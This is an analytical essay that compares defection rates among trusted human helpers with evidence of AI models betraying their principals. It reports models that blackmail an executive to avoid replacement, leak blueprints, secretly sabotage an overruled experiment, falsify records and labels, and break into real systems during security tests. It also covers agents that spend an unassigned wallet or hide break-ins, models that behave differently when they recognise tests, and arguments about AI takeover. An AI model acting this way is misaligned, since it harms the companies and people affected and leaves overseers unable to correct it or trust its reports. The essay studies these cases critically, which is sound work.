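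Continuous vetting finds people whom entry checks missed. Figures for contractors from DCSA (2021), the Defense Department's vetting agency, suggest that continuous checks and incident reports led to about 1,150 of roughly 2,500 denials and revocations. These were again mostly cases of crime, debt, drugs and personal conduct, and the figures don't show how many of the people were likely to defect. Like a failed polygraph, an alert about a debt will nearly always concern someone who isn't a spy. A spy who pays her bills and commits no other crimes may never trigger an alert.

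More data would not easily make vetting better at predicting who will spy. Over 20 million people have held American security clearances since World War II, about 100,000 for every convicted spy. A computer model trained on so few cases, with such varied motives, would have little chance of learning what future spies have in common.

### What this means for testing an AI

Developers can examine an AI model in ways that no employer can examine a person. They can put it in a fake office with fake secrets, offer it a bribe, erase its memory of the offer and start again with a slightly different one. The closest human equivalent is a sting in which an FBI agent poses as a Russian officer, which the FBI uses on a few people it already suspects. Thousands of trials can reveal rare misbehaviour that a single interview would almost certainly miss. They can also put an upper bound on how often the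 model misbehaves under the test conditions.

Some difficulties of screening people are less serious for AI. A model doesn't get divorced or run up gambling debts, so if its developers leave it unchanged, its behaviour in a test may remain a good guide to its later behaviour for longer than a person's would. New instructions or situations can still change what it does. Wrongly rejecting a model wastes its developer's money and time, but doesn't ruin anyone's career. The National Research Council advised that a strict threshold makes more sense when false alarms do little harm.

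Untrustworthy models may also be more common than spies, who are so rare that most people who fail even a good test are innocent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a new model would betray its principal, and developers have a test as good as the strict polygraph in the example. A failed test would raise the chance from 10 to 36 per cent, and a pass would lower it to under 3 per cent. Both results would be useful, though a developer might reasonably want the chance to be lower still before deploying millions of copies that share the same flaw.

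This reasoning fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. Human job applicants show how this can happen. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared matched studies and found that the correlation between personality test scores and the outcomes they were meant to predict was 0.27 when little depended on the result and 0.12 when a job did. The researchers attribute the difference to faking. Unlike an applicant, a model may not know that it is being judged, but an artificial situation can contain clues, such as a bribe that is too convenient or an office where nobody sends routine emails.

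Repeating tests doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising them, just as a second polygraph doesn't help with a well-trained spy. Suppose a model would misbehave on 1 in 1,000 real occasions, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 10,000 trials, developers would expect to see about ten failures. If it recognised 99 per cent of them, they would expect 0.1, and would most likely see none. They could make up for this by running a million trials, but no number would be enough if the model recognised every one. To judge how much evidence a clean result provides, they would need to know how often the model mistook the test for real work.

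## How often AI models misbehave when trusted

AI models already have some of the access that cleared staff have. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reports that the US military runs models on its classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Apollo wants the government to test and monitor these models much as it vets and monitors people, because most insider threat rules were written with only people in mind. It calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The memorandum gives no defection rate for either, so it can't show that they are equally likely to defect, though the damage they could do may be similar.

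A rate for AI also needs a different unit. Developers usually count runs, where a run is one attempt at a task from a fresh start. An employee's year of work might correspond to hundreds or thousands of runs, so the same amount of misconduct gives a much lower rate per run than per person per year. Misconduct also has to be deliberate to count as defection, which is hard to establish for a model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This is more useful evidence of intent than most embezzlers leave, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

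### Blackmail and leaking at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. Each played "Alex", an AI that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, Alex learned that an executive called Kyle planned to have it replaced later that day and was having an affair. In another, a rival firm asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

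Anthropic varied the pressure on the model. Sometimes Alex had instructions to serve American interests, and the company then changed direction. Sometimes it faced replacement, and sometimes both. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives the results of 100 runs per model in each condition, including these:

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
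|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 | 62% | 33% | 60% |

The clearest evidence of defection comes from the runs in which Alex faced only replacement, a third of which ended in blackmail. Alex had no assigned goal in these runs, and the new model would have the same priorities as the old one. In the runs where the company had given Alex a goal and then abandoned it, a model that leaked the blueprints was going against its employer's current wishes but arguably following its written instructions.

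When both pressures were present, explicitly forbidding the behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 per cent.

When Anthropic removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. This is reassuring, but 100 runs without misbehaviour are still consistent with a true misbehaviour rate of about 3 per cent.

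### How much the contrived scenes matter

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and closed off the harmless alternatives. In the scenario, for example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board. The emails also mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together. Anthropic admits that this may have led models to use the affair simply because it was there.

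The 96 per cent is therefore the rate in one of the worst situations the researchers could devise, and we can infer little from it about ordinary work. The equivalent human figure would be the share of employees who would resort to blackmail if someone had made sure that nothing else could save their jobs. That share is surely well below 96 per cent, but nobody has measured it.

To check whether the models misbehaved only because they recognised a test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before acting. Over 500 runs, it called the situation a test 65 per cent of the time and real 21 per cent of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called a test and in 55 per cent of those it called real. This counts against the idea that it was only acting out what it thought the testers wanted, though a model playing out a story might also write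 that the story is real.

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that comes fairly close. After a volunteer who helped maintain a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

### Why the blackmail rate fell

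Newer Claude models rarely blackmail anyone in these tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenes much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but this made it look more trustworthy than it was, because in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

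Training on similar scenes doesn't directly explain the later models' scores, because Anthropic didn't use it for them. Kutasov and colleagues also compared several kinds of training on the older Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenes in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
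| Similar scenes in which it also reasons about its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Giving users advice on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice training is the most encouraging result. Its conversations looked very different from the tests because the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. It also needed only 1/28 as much data as the largest set of scenes resembling the tests. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The models seem to have learned something more general than to avoid blackmail in one test scenario.

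It is uncertain how much more trustworthy the newer models are, because some of them recognise the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar set of tests on Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested (report quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained since 2025 may also have read about the blackmail test online. That test would not detect a model that quietly distorts the evidence it summarises, and Graves (2026) says in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that intelligence agencies have more to fear from such a model.

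OpenAI and Apollo Research had a similar problem when they trained models not to deceive. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), they taught two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly doing poor work. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of runs for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and they acted covertly more often when they didn't recognise one. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than the roughly thirtyfold drop measured in the tests.

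### Sabotage, fraud and false labels

Lynch and colleagues tested models from 2026 for other kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objected to an experiment, but the project's leader overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. In 12 of the 240 runs, the model secretly interfered with the experiment, and 11 of those runs used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another 88 runs, the model blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. That is still defection, though a manager can quickly undo interference that the model admits.

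Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test most often, in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion doesn't seem to have made much difference.

A second scenario tested whether models would help a company's founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. Models falsified company records in 119 of 260 runs. DeepSeek V4 did so every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The models that falsified records did what a dishonest principal wanted, as did the AI models that cheated at dice when Köbis and colleagues' participants asked them to.

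Claude models did worse when their task was to judge another AI. They read transcripts in which that AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and had to label whether it had followed its instructions, so the correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time when a truthful answer would supposedly train future models not to refuse. Its error rate fell to 17 per cent when a truthful answer would no longer be used that way and a false one would be penalised. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent. Both models gave far fewer wrong labels when they could openly decline to answer, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17 per cent of cases.

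These models falsified a record because they disapproved of how their principal would use it, which makes them more like Ana Montes than like a thief. Other companies' models mislabelled only 1 to 14 per cent of cases. But the comparison is unfair to Claude, because the researchers chose issues that Claude models tend to care about.

None of these rates is a good basis for ranking models. The researchers again searched for scenes that produced bad behaviour, and a model with no defections in 20 runs could easily have a true defection rate of 10 per cent.

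### Real break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but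 stopped when it realised the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abort its task.

That makes seven runs, and the rate depends enormously on what we divide by:

| Runs or transcripts searched | Number | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts with possible signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
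| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

Most of these runs gave the model little chance to defect, just as some clearance holders never see a secret. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach outside systems and had a reason to attack them, but Anthropic hasn't published that number.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The overall rate of such actions was low mainly because the situation rarely arose.

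In October Anthropic reported further incidents, in which Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, and one page had a police form for tips about an unsolved killing. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and buying things but did not cover forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

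### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Forlini (2026) describes several in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it, after repeatedly questioning in its chain of thought whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and spent some of it to finish its task.

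Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI often took months to find them. For example, it didn't discover the wallet payment of 26 June until September. A count in July would have missed many of them, just as early counts of spies miss those discovered later. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, so it may find later incidents sooner.

Like ACFE's file of frauds, a list of 19 incidents doesn't give a rate unless we know how many runs went well. We can't use it to compare companies either. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's complaint that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents, so each company has largely decided for itself what to publish.

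### Overzealous or disloyal?

A salesman defects if he knowingly breaks his firm's rules, whether he bribes an official to win the firm a contract or sells its customer list to a rival. Selling the list is better evidence of disloyalty, because the bribe was meant to help the firm.

Most of the real incidents resemble the bribe. Anthropic found no sign in its four break-ins that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task, tried to hide what it had done, or worked with other agents. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who attributes the OpenAI incidents to training in which automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating.

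It is harder to say whether the models knew they were doing wrong. In July Anthropic blamed the break-ins mostly on the faulty set-up, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on those statements. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers showed the same evidence, without the earlier events, to other copies of the model, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Making the evidence in the original run clearer barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

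Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It is similar to an employee keeping a lost wallet and telling himself he was too busy to report it. A model that reasons this way may never knowingly defect, but it does the same harm to the companies it breaks into.

Opus 4.7 was easier to correct. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was within the scope of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear instructions can therefore prevent some overzealous behaviour, whereas a disloyal helper would ignore them.

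Some of OpenAI's incidents look worse. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents broke into the company's own systems during tests and sometimes tried to conceal it. Concealment shows that an agent was doing something its principal would want to stop, though it doesn't prove disloyalty by itself, since the agent might hide its cheating only to get credit for the task.

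*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent evaluation group METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

### No published rate for ordinary use

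No developer seems to have published how often its models defect per task or per session in ordinary use. The closest figures come from Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives them as shares of completions, meaning single responses:

| Behaviour | Share of completions | Equivalent to |
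|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Gaining extra permissions through a subordinate agent | Under 0.01% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 |
| Unauthorised data transfer | Under 0.0002% | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 |

A long task can take hundreds of completions. If a task took 200 and misbehaviour occurred at random, these limits would mean that the model got around a restriction in at most 1 task in 50 and was clearly dishonest in at most 1 in 2,500. The real rates could be far lower, because these are upper limits, or higher, because the figures include only the misbehaviour that monitoring found. Anthropic later tested some newer monitors on its July incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5.

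The rate is much higher in conversations that people posted on X. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 incidents of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 260. But people are far more likely to post a conversation in which an AI lied to them than one in which it completed a routine task, so the rate in ordinary use must be much lower.

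OpenAI probably has the data for a better estimate. Its monitoring system reviews tens of millions of agent interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI warns in *Misalignment monitoring* that the system can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems, so someone would have to investigate a sample of the flagged interactions and a random sample of the rest to estimate a defection rate.

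## What the human cases share, and how AI differs

No one has published a figure for how often AI systems betray their principals in ordinary use, so the human figures are still the most reliable ones for trusted helpers.

| Helpers | Act counted | Yearly rate | Quality of the headcount | Hidden share | Vetting | Monitoring | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance holders | Known spying | 1 in 3 million | Good after 2010, partly guessed before | Half to nine tenths | Background investigation | Light between reviews | Often nothing, sometimes a fortune |
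| US nuclear weapons staff | Removal for any reason | 1 in 25 | Good | Unknown | Investigation, medical records, interview | Constant, and nobody is alone with a weapon | Almost none from a launch, more from theft |
| Afghan soldiers and police | Attack on coalition troops | 1 in 27,000 | Fair | Small for fatal attacks | Weak until 2012 | Armed guards from 2012 | No money, and often death |
| Retail employees | Taking or borrowing money | 1 in 37 | Good (random sample) | Unknown, since some thieves lie | Varies by company | Varies by company | Cash |
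| Hospital employees | Taking or using patients' medication | 1 in 13 | Good (random sample) | Unknown, since some thieves lie | Varies by hospital | Varies by hospital | Drugs |
| Executives of large companies | Starting a securities fraud | Perhaps 1 in 100 | Guessed | Two thirds, included in the rate | Unknown | Auditors, investors, regulators | Very large |
| US financial advisers | Recorded misconduct | 1 in 167 | Very good | Perhaps two thirds | Exams and a public record | Firms and regulators | Commissions and clients' savings |
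| Attorneys and deputies in England and Wales | Court action | 1 in 27,000 | Poor (many arrangements aren't in use) | Unknown, probably large | The client or a court chooses | Light | Up to everything the client owns |

Coups are missing from the table because their rate is per government, and the honesty experiments are missing because they have no yearly rate.

### Where the figures agree

The rates run from 1 in 13 to 1 in 3 million, but much of that range comes from differences in what was counted. If we counted only fraud, the rate for financial advisers would be about 14 times lower. The rate for clearance holders would be about 20 times higher if we counted leaks as well as spying. Commanders removed most of the people in the nuclear figure for drugs, drink or a bad attitude, so it isn't a defection rate. The gap between spying and taking cash is wide enough that it would remain under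 any plausible share of undetected cases. Most of the other gaps could disappear, so the table can't reliably rank professions by honesty.

Comparisons within one group are more reliable because the definition of defection stays the same. Known spying is about five times as common among people with Top Secret clearances as among those with Secret clearances. In shops, factories and hospitals, theft is most common in the jobs with the freest access to things worth taking. New misconduct is more common among financial advisers whose firms serve ordinary savers than among other advisers. In each case, people with better opportunities to defect did so more often, although some may have sought out those opportunities.

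The workplace matters too. Egan and colleagues found that advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives had misconduct records. They also cite Dimmock and colleagues, who found that fraud spreads through advisers' career networks. So human defections aren't independent of one another, even when nobody conspires.

How much people stand to gain poorly predicts whether they will defect. Most recent American spies whose earnings are known received no money, and many of the Afghan attackers died. An employer who looks only for people short of money will miss people like these.

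The table can't show how well vetting or monitoring works. Principals check people most carefully where a betrayal would do the most damage, and closer monitoring raises the number of known betrayals even if it lowers the actual number.

### Conscience and affection

The die-rolling experiments suggest that some honesty comes from inside the helper, but a conscience can also lead someone to defect. Herbig describes Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for three decades with his wife Gwendolyn. They took no payment, and at their sentencing they said they shared the ideals of the Cuban revolution. The judge noted that they were unrepentant.

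Affection can work against a principal in the same way. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a Top Secret clearance, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii. At 59 he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference, and they became lovers. He told her about nuclear war plans and missile defences, and listed her under a man's name on the forms declaring his foreign contacts. His lawyer said he had done it "for the love of a woman".

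An AI may be able to have something that functions like a conscience, whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic trained an older Claude model to give ethical advice, which made it behave much better in tests. Like a human conscience, this also seems able to lead an AI to act against its principal, since newer Claude models falsified labels when they disapproved of their principal's plans.

Affection is harder to reproduce. A nurse grows fond of a patient over years, while many AI systems start each task with no memory of the person they are helping.

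A human conscience also relies on other people. According to *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, societies use formal and informal institutions to settle which acts are acceptable, and they bring people's behaviour into line with that rather than giving everyone the same innate preferences. An AI with excellent values might still not know what a particular workplace accepts, such as whether a hospital lets its nurses take bandages home.

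### Reputation and punishment

In Clark and Hollinger's survey, the employees who thought they would be caught stole the least. Prison and dismissal matter to people with families and mortgages, but they have no clear equivalent for AI. Martin and Mercer point out in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that it is uncertain whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable, and that there is no agreement on who should answer for it instead. Paul Martin used to run the British government agency for protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute.

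Developers can replace or retrain a model, but this threat works only if the model has a goal of avoiding it, and a model with that goal may resist. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a model that faced only replacement resorted to blackmail in a third of runs. The results suggest that a goal of avoiding replacement is risky to rely on, though they weren't a fair test of deterrence, because the company in the scenario planned to replace the model however well it behaved.

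Reputation may carry over to AI better. Martin and Mercer suggest that a public body could keep a record of wrongdoing by AI systems, much as BrokerCheck does for financial advisers. Each entry would be more informative than an entry about an adviser, because one copy's misconduct is strong evidence about every other copy of the same model, while an adviser's misconduct is only weak evidence about his colleagues. But developers replace their models so often that few would build up a long record.

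### Limited power and the need for accomplices

Many people are harmless partly because they can't do much alone. The spy Kendall Myers, for example, had to memorise secrets or take notes at work. An AI with the same access could read and copy all the files in a fraction of the time. Organisations deploy AI because it can process large volumes of data, so it tends to start with wider access than a person would have. It could also get more access by telling a manager that it can't finish its work otherwise.

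A person who needs accomplices takes a risk with each approach, because anyone who refuses may report it. Launching a land-based missile required four willing officers, and none could be sure the other three would agree. With copies of one AI model, whatever makes one copy willing to defect will probably make the others willing too. Giving each of two copies one of the two keys to a vault is more like giving both keys to one person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents that do research. Their errors are correlated, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

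Martin and Mercer recommend using models from several companies to check one another. That should help, though models trained on largely the same text may share some faults.

People outside the organisation are a more independent check. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips in ACFE's fraud cases. They can complain about an AI too, if they notice what it has done to them.

### Hanson and the economics of hired agents

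For decades, economists have studied principals who can't fully watch their agents. The economist Robin Hanson drew on this work in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) to criticise Christiano's account of how people might gradually lose control to AI. In that account, some AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as reported profits, instead of what people want, and others seek influence for themselves.

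An agent who knows things the principal doesn't can earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra an agency rent. The principal may also get worse work than a perfectly faithful agent would do. Hanson finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an agent produces $100 of value and the principal loses $10 of it. A more capable agent who produces $200 would then cost her $20, leaving her with $180 instead of $90. She would be worse off only if her loss rose by more than the extra $100. Hanson knew of no study that found anything like this.

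He also points out that the models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever, and still predict modest losses. Other factors make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can coordinate. AI copies are easy to replace, which should help the principal, but they may also coordinate very well, which would make them harder to manage.

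Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom, and he doubts that cleverer managers would make the child worse off. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered with real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the main administrator deposed ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions will punish if they go too far, and that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it.

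A list of deposed child rulers, like a file of convicted embezzlers, includes only the cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how common they are. One of Armstrong's readers objected that the useful figure is how often child rulers lost their thrones compared with adult rulers. Similar rates would be some evidence that the gap in ability did little harm, but neither Armstrong nor Hanson gives them. Another reader noted that Hanson was asking whether clever agents are dangerous on average, while Christiano's worry requires only that some of them are.

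In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economic literature on principals and agents and talked to several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In the vast majority of models, the principal also knows every action open to the agent. One of the main fears about a very clever AI is that it will do something its principal never thought of. Those models rule this out by assumption, so they can't show that it is unlikely.

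Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce any contract the two sides sign. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable while AIs are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AIs enforce the contract. It isn't reasonable for an AI that the police and the army can't restrain.

Carlier and Davidson also thought Hanson had misread Christiano, whose scenario requires only ordinary agency rents, which AIs would collect for years before using their wealth and influence against people. Similarly, a gardener's employment can be economically normal even if he saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer. Even so, they wanted economists to build new models of how much AI agents could earn. Complex tasks would probably raise the figure, and competition between copies would lower it.

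Hanson replied that people can object to the assumptions of any theory, and that those who think AI is a special case should produce models that show it. That is a fair demand, but the existing models still aren't evidence about agents much cleverer than their principals. His argument is strongest for AI of roughly human ability, working where courts and competitors function. It is weakest where the principal, like a client with dementia, can't check the accounts or complain, and the figures for human helpers are poor there too.

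A more recent theory puts the disagreement in a more practical form. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes handing an agent every possible decision, which requires almost perfect alignment, from handing over particular kinds of decision, which can make sense even if the agent's values are moderately different. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a good decision is worth $100 and a bad one nothing, and a principal gets 70 per cent right, so she earns $70 on average. Her helper shares her interests in 90 per cent of decisions and gets 95 per cent of those right, but deliberately chooses badly in the rest:

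0.90 × 0.95 × $100 = $85.50

She gains by delegating, even though the helper betrays her one time in ten. But if one decision in 1,000 lets the helper take $100,000, and it always takes the money, she loses another $100 per decision on average, which is more than the helper earns for her. She should keep those decisions for herself and delegate the others.

### Do safe motives have to be human?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI motives to be alien. If so, AI would lack much of what keeps people faithful. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training an AI with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who had many children yet produced people who use contraception. Training likewise rewards behaviour without controlling which motives produce it. They think the result will be a mix of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour during training. They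 also think at least one of those drives is likely to be open-ended, so the AI will always want a little more matter and energy, and a sufficiently powerful AI will take them from us.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed this argument in a 2025 essay, shortly before he started work at Anthropic. He isn't sure AI motives will be so alien. Today's models learn from human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their behaviour. By contrast, early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that natural selection could turn into a goal. Carlsmith also notes that when models have misbehaved, their goals have mostly been ones people can recognise, such as finishing a task or staying in operation. But he finds it plausible that their motives are stranger than they look.

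Carlsmith's main reply is that safe AI doesn't need motives exactly like ours. An AI with complete control of the future might need exactly the right values, because it would push them to extremes. Carlsmith instead wants developers to build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in a few odd cases. The second AI is still safe if none of those cases matters. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether some strange hypothetical counts as a lie and still both be honest with their employer.

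The argument depends on how the AI uses the concept. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. If the AI uses schmonesty as a filter in this way, a slight flaw in the concept matters only when an odd case comes up, but if it tries to make the world as schmonest as possible, it will seek out those cases.

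Carlsmith admits that filters can fail. An AI that wants to make money and won't lie may look for a harmful plan that involves no lying. If developers then forbid that plan, it may find a similar one. A prohibition can also be too weak to stop the AI when the prize is large, or so strong that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. Strange motives make all of this harder to predict. He calls relying on a smarter-than-human AI with alien drives "extremely dangerous", though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

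The two sides also differ on how easily an AI could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a slight wish for power would be enough. Carlsmith thinks that for a less capable AI, the chance of failure and a reluctance to break the rules could outweigh that wish. So few Afghan soldiers attacked the coalition that the human record gives his view some support, but not for an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear.

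Carlsmith observes that people resist being killed or brainwashed, the closest human equivalents of shutting an AI down and rewriting its values. This weakens the argument from human helpers because it makes people poor examples of full corrigibility, although they also aren't trying to wipe out humanity. An employee who hands back the keys on the last day has accepted the loss of a job, which is much less serious than death or brainwashing. Soldiers come closer, since they obey orders that may get them killed, but armies also punish those who refuse.

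His case for optimism weakens the argument from trusted human helpers. If a safe AI can have motives quite unlike ours, faithful bookkeepers and nurses are weaker evidence that such an AI is possible, because they are faithful for human reasons. Most of the evidence would have to come from how AI itself behaves.

### Human and AI insiders compared

Martin and Mercer think the idea of an insider applies equally to people and to AI. They compare the two on intent, outside influence, secrecy, timing, access and accountability, among other things. The table adds further differences.

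| Feature | Human helper | AI helper |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Investigators infer it from conduct and confessions | Written reasoning gives clues, but may not match the real cause |
| Outside influence | Recruiters offer money or friendship, or make threats | Attackers can slip instructions into text the model reads |
| Secrecy | The best spies may never come to light | Works faster, and may have read about every known case |
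| Timing | Most insiders turn after they join | May be unsafe from the start, or change with new data or instructions |
| Access | Tends to grow with years of service | Often wide from the start, and can grow |
| Accountability | Dismissal, lawsuits, prison | No agreed equivalent |
| Copies | Every person is different | Copies share the same flaws |
| Private needs | Debts, illness, family, pride | None of these, though a task can create needs |
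| Inspection | Nobody can read an employee's mind | Researchers can partly examine the model's workings |
| Testing | A few tests, which the person remembers | Thousands of tests, each from a fresh start |
| Correction | Advice and discipline | Developers can retrain the model |

Some vetting methods have rough equivalents for AI. Martin and Mercer compare a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, to a CV, and the country where a company built the model to an applicant's nationality. They also suggest that a model might become more trustworthy if its instructions said it was a happy, loyal employee. That suggestion seems optimistic, since a general reminder about fairness did little to stop the newer AI models in Köbis and colleagues' experiment from cheating at dice.

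The two writers had little evidence in early 2025. One of their examples is a small robot that led twelve others out of a Shanghai showroom. They also thought that language models could mislead people but not lie, because models have no awareness of what is true. OpenAI's later reports of agents that tried to hide their break-ins make that view harder to defend. Whether the agent was aware of anything also makes little difference to the security staff handling a break-in.

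### Advantages of an AI helper

An AI has none of the private troubles that can turn a long-serving employee into a thief. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) claims more broadly that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but predicts that this will change as agents begin to act for many people and organisations whose aims the other parties don't know. Even an agent with no agenda can come to need something. The OpenAI model that spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet did so only to finish its task.

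Developers can also look inside a model, which nobody can do with a bookkeeper, and they have found internal patterns that correspond to ideas people recognise. Carlsmith warns that this evidence is selective, because researchers are more likely to notice and report the patterns they understand. So a developer who finds a pattern for honesty can't conclude that nothing else in the model is worrying.

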